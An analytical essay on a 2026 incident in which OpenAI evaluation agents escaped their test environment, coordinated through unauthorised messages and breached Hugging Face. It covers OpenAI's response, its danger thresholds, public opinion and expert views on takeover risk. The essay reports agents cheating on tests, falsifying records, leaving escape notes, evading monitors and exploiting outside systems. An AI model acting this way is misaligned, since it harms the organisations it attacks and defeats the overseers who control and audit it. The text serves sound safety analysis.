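The first signs came two months earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unauthorised message between agents to 12 May and the first unauthorised internet access to 26 May. An internal team noticed such activity in late May. On 27 June a security tool flagged the messages, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes a Reuters report that an agent had also left notes on how to escape OpenAI's constraints. Reuters could not establish whether the notes were connected to the July breach.

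On 26 June, METR (2026), an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that it had detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. METR was partly reassured, reasoning that if OpenAI was detecting and reporting this kind of misbehaviour, it would probably detect worse tendencies too.

On 4 July, heavy agent activity caused an outage. OpenAI's security team rebuilt the affected service, and evaluations resumed, but by 8 July agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet again. They broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July.

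METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about the program that scored their test.

Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. We can't calculate an incident rate from these counts without the number of test runs, but they make it unlikely that the cause was unique to OpenAI.

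### What OpenAI said about the danger

In August, OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot". It said that highly capable agents without proper safeguards could now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody had directed. By this account, the danger depends on both an agent's capability and its safeguards. OpenAI did not give an earlier probability for such a breach, so outsiders can't tell how much it revised its belief.

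METR's belief is easier to check because METR explained it in June. It trusted OpenAI to notice serious misbehaviour, partly because OpenAI extensively monitored its internal use of the models. In July, OpenAI took nine days to connect the attack with its agents. But the monitors that read agents' reasoning were not running on those evaluations, so the breach is stronger evidence about where OpenAI used its monitors than about how well they work.

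OpenAI says its current monitors would have caught the activity more than a day before the breach. But during the investigation it used hindsight to make its monitoring better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so the result may overstate how well the monitors would detect new kinds.

### The declared threshold

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, declares thresholds for several kinds of danger. As Platformer quotes it, a model is "Critical" in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. OpenAI commits to halting development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Some safety experts thought the July breach showed that OpenAI had reached this level. The agents did exploit unknown flaws, but it is debatable whether they did so in "many" critical systems.

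According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company said on 7 August that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra was Critical. On 1 September it named Astra as its first model at that level. The later statement is much more informative, because "cannot rule out" is consistent with a probability of 5% or 95%. Neither statement changed the declared threshold. OpenAI had revised its view of one model's capabilities rather than its view of where danger begins.

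A model other than Astra was mainly responsible for the breach, and OpenAI had not classified that model as Critical. So real harm occurred below the declared threshold, as OpenAI applied it. This suggests the threshold was too high for agents running with reduced safeguards, though it is weaker evidence about models running with full safeguards.

### What OpenAI did

OpenAI paused training twice and released a new model in between.

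| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| August | Two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for models intended for release |
| 28 August | Largest planned training run restarts |
| 3 September | Limited release of Astra begins |
| 20 September | A research model gains limited internet access, and OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models |
| Late September | Reuters reports that OpenAI has shelved the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests |
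| 1 October | Training resumes without access to the live internet |

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed its October restart of training on the 23rd. The second pause had lasted 11 days. In Liski and Salanié's model, a planner that has cut back resumes once enough time without an incident has made a hidden catastrophe less likely. Eleven days would rarely be enough, so the case for restarting depended on OpenAI's repairs.

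In June, OpenAI staff let an evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rules, staff should respond to the most severe alerts by pausing the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This means they have to justify continuing rather than stopping. A rule like this can work even if staff still believe that most alerts are harmless.

The pauses do not reveal how dangerous OpenAI thought its models were, since competition or pressure from regulators could also have shaped its decisions.

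### Whether the public changed its mind

Polls about worry over AI are a poor guide to the effect of the breach. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults that ended on 20 September, 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Both polls came after the breach, so they don't compare opinion before and after it. If the August sample was about as large, chance alone would produce a gap of at least three points about one time in eight.

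YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The rise among liberals can't be attributed to the summer of 2026 alone, because the comparison spans three years and an earlier YouGov poll had already found this concern growing during 2025.

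Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) put the same core questions to 1,330 American adults in February and March and to 1,320 in June and July. The second survey ended two days before OpenAI admitted its part in the breach. Repeating the questions could allow a better comparison by showing how opinion had moved since then, although other AI news would also have affected the answers.

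People can also think a danger is likely without giving it much priority. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended on 3 June. In the poll, 27% of voters thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

The Existential Risk Observatory found growing public awareness of the risk that AI could destroy humanity, and cautiously suggested that the summer's incidents contributed. However, people can be aware of this risk without believing it is real.

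Some people say the breach changed their minds. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, someone who already worked on AI safety writes that they had put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5–15% and now think a serious loss of control is the default outcome unless society responds. They attribute the change to the vividness of the incident and admit to relying heavily on gut feeling. This is one person's account, and people whose views stayed the same have less reason to write about it.

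### Correctable failures

One reading is that the incidents came from ordinary failures that companies know how to fix. *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, a Bloomberg editorial in The Korea Times, blames oversight and engineering flaws more than mysterious new capabilities, and recommends known remedies such as better isolation and continuous monitoring.

OpenAI's account supports much of this. The company had switched off safeguards that protect its customers and given the agents some tasks that may have been impossible. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

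After the breach, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's safeguards could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same test. But the number of agents also matters, and METR says OpenAI launched tens of thousands. If 700 of 20,000 agents joined the attack, a hundredfold reduction would still leave about seven. Those seven might achieve little, or might be enough to recruit others.

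The editorial appeared after the incidents, but its interpretation of them implies that escapes should become rarer and shorter as companies isolate and monitor their agents properly. The September incident only partly fits this. A configuration error caused it, and OpenAI says it contained the incident, but the model escaped after weeks of work on security.

Finding another flaw does little to support the view that known practices are enough, because every escape from a closed environment goes through some weakness that investigators can find afterwards. Better evidence would be how often agents look for a way out when their tasks are solvable, and whether they can get past monitors that are switched on and working. If agents often got past such monitors, that would be strong evidence against this view.

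### A sign that loss of control is closer

In the Hinton Lectures of November 2026, Paul Christiano argued that there is a high risk of AI systems taking control from humans within three years. He put the chance at roughly even if companies developed AI as fast and as easily as they could. He called this a subjective judgement, not based on a quantitative model or a set of comparable cases. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself.

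According to the host's summary of the lectures, the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The main elements missing were treating humans as obstacles and aiming for complete control. The main dispute is whether those elements are a short step away or an enormous one.

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, thinks the incident was more than halfway from the cheating seen six months earlier to a full takeover. She was struck by the number of agents, their cooperation and their attempts to alter the records of what they had done. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained falsified entries, all of them small. Many agents joined the attack even though they noted in their reasoning that it was outside their task. But OpenAI reports that some agents refused to take part, and that a few acted to stop the transfer of private data.

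Christiano said that recent months had brought roughly what one might expect to see shortly before something very bad happened. He said this after the breach, so it is an interpretation rather than a successful forecast. Cotra lists five things she had got wrong beforehand, including the attack's scale and purpose. Her surprise gives her reason to revise her belief a good deal, but it also means her earlier view had not predicted these events.

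In late August she forecast that within six months the most advanced agents would probably be able to keep a hidden and lasting presence inside an AI company. Developers could test this in a controlled setting by giving agents every opportunity to do it. Repeated failures by the best agents in early 2027 would count against her forecast.

Christiano's broader claim is harder to test by waiting. Suppose someone considers two hypotheses equally likely. Under the first, there is a 50% risk of takeover within three years, arising at a constant rate, and under the second there is no risk. A year without a takeover would lower the probability of the first hypothesis only from 50% to 44%. Smaller events, such as escapes that agents actively conceal, would distinguish between the two hypotheses sooner.

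The readings are partly compatible. The flaws in July may have been ordinary and repairable, and the agents' readiness to use them may still have been a sign of worse to come. The disagreement is about whether companies can repair their defences faster than agents become able to defeat them.

### What repairs change

Repairing the test environment makes the July breach weaker evidence that agents will escape by the same route again, but it does not affect other inferences from the breach. Patching a server does not change what an agent will do when it cannot complete a task. OpenAI found that one training run had rewarded agents for probing their surroundings, and correcting that requires different training. A patch also would not explain why staff failed to act on the warnings in May and June.

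OpenAI had rebuilt the affected service just before the July breach, and the agents got out again almost immediately. Its security team had dealt with a technical fault without understanding what the messages between agents implied, much as NASA treated foam damage as a maintenance issue. The later repairs were far more extensive, and the September escape came more than two months after the breach. But training had stopped for part of that time, which weakens the longer gap as evidence of improvement.

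Before restarting training in October, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its defences. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company's finding that the agents escaped, reached the live internet and communicated across barriers. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially" exploit while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether a harder route exists. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that its models now practise on stored copies of web pages.

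METR and Redwood Research also said in October that an earlier review had found several weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified this.

Comparing the flaws that separate teams find would help estimate how many remain. Suppose one team finds ten flaws and another finds eight, with four in common. The second team found four of the first team's ten, or 40%. If it found the same share of all flaws, there are about 20, of which six are still unknown. The true number is probably higher, because the flaws that one team misses are often hard for the other to find too.

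Repairs also do not undo earlier harm. Axios reports that on 19 July another OpenAI model used access that earlier agents had left behind. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Some of this activity therefore took place before July, during a period that had seemed quiet.

### Whether the next warning will be as clear

Platformer describes critics who dismissed the breach as a marketing stunt or said that software without intentions is nothing to worry about. The marketing explanation doesn't fit the timeline well, because Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI had connected it to its own agents. The point about intentions doesn't affect the risk estimate much either, because the rate at which agents break into other companies' systems is the same whether or not they intend anything.

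Cotra doubts there will be another warning this clear, because later agents may conceal their actions better and companies may play incidents down. METR made a similar point in June, saying that a large drop in visible misbehaviour in future models could make it more concerned.

If agents conceal their escapes, a record with no known incidents is weaker evidence of safety, just as it is when rivals hide incidents. A company that wants to treat such a record as evidence therefore has to test its monitors regularly, for example by staging escapes without telling the people on duty.

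### Whether AI has a single threshold

The breach is hard to describe with one fixed danger threshold. OpenAI's framework has separate thresholds for cybersecurity and for AI that improves itself, so a model may be past one and well short of the other. Even within cybersecurity, the same model can be much more dangerous with fewer safeguards.

Capability is difficult to measure. METR estimates how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete with a 50% success rate. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider either figure robust. An actor that doesn't know its own capability level will struggle to infer the danger threshold from what happens at that level.

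The number of agents and their ability to communicate also matter. Suppose an escape requires three separate discoveries, and each agent has a 1% chance of making each one. A single agent has a one in a million chance of making all three. Among 1,000 agents working alone, the chance that at least one makes all three is about 0.1%. If the 1,000 agents can share what they find, the chance that the group makes all three is more than 99.9%. Communication can therefore move a group from well below the threshold to far above it without making any agent more capable. METR found that the agents in July reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone.

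Staying at the same level of capability doesn't make a developer safe either, because thousands of running agents get new chances to find a flaw every day. The simple rule for updating on a threshold can still help if the developer compares only runs made under similar conditions. For each run, it would need to record the model, the safeguards, the number of agents, how long they worked and whether their tasks could be solved. The developer would then not treat a month without incidents among 50 closely monitored agents as evidence about 20,000 agents with fewer safeguards.
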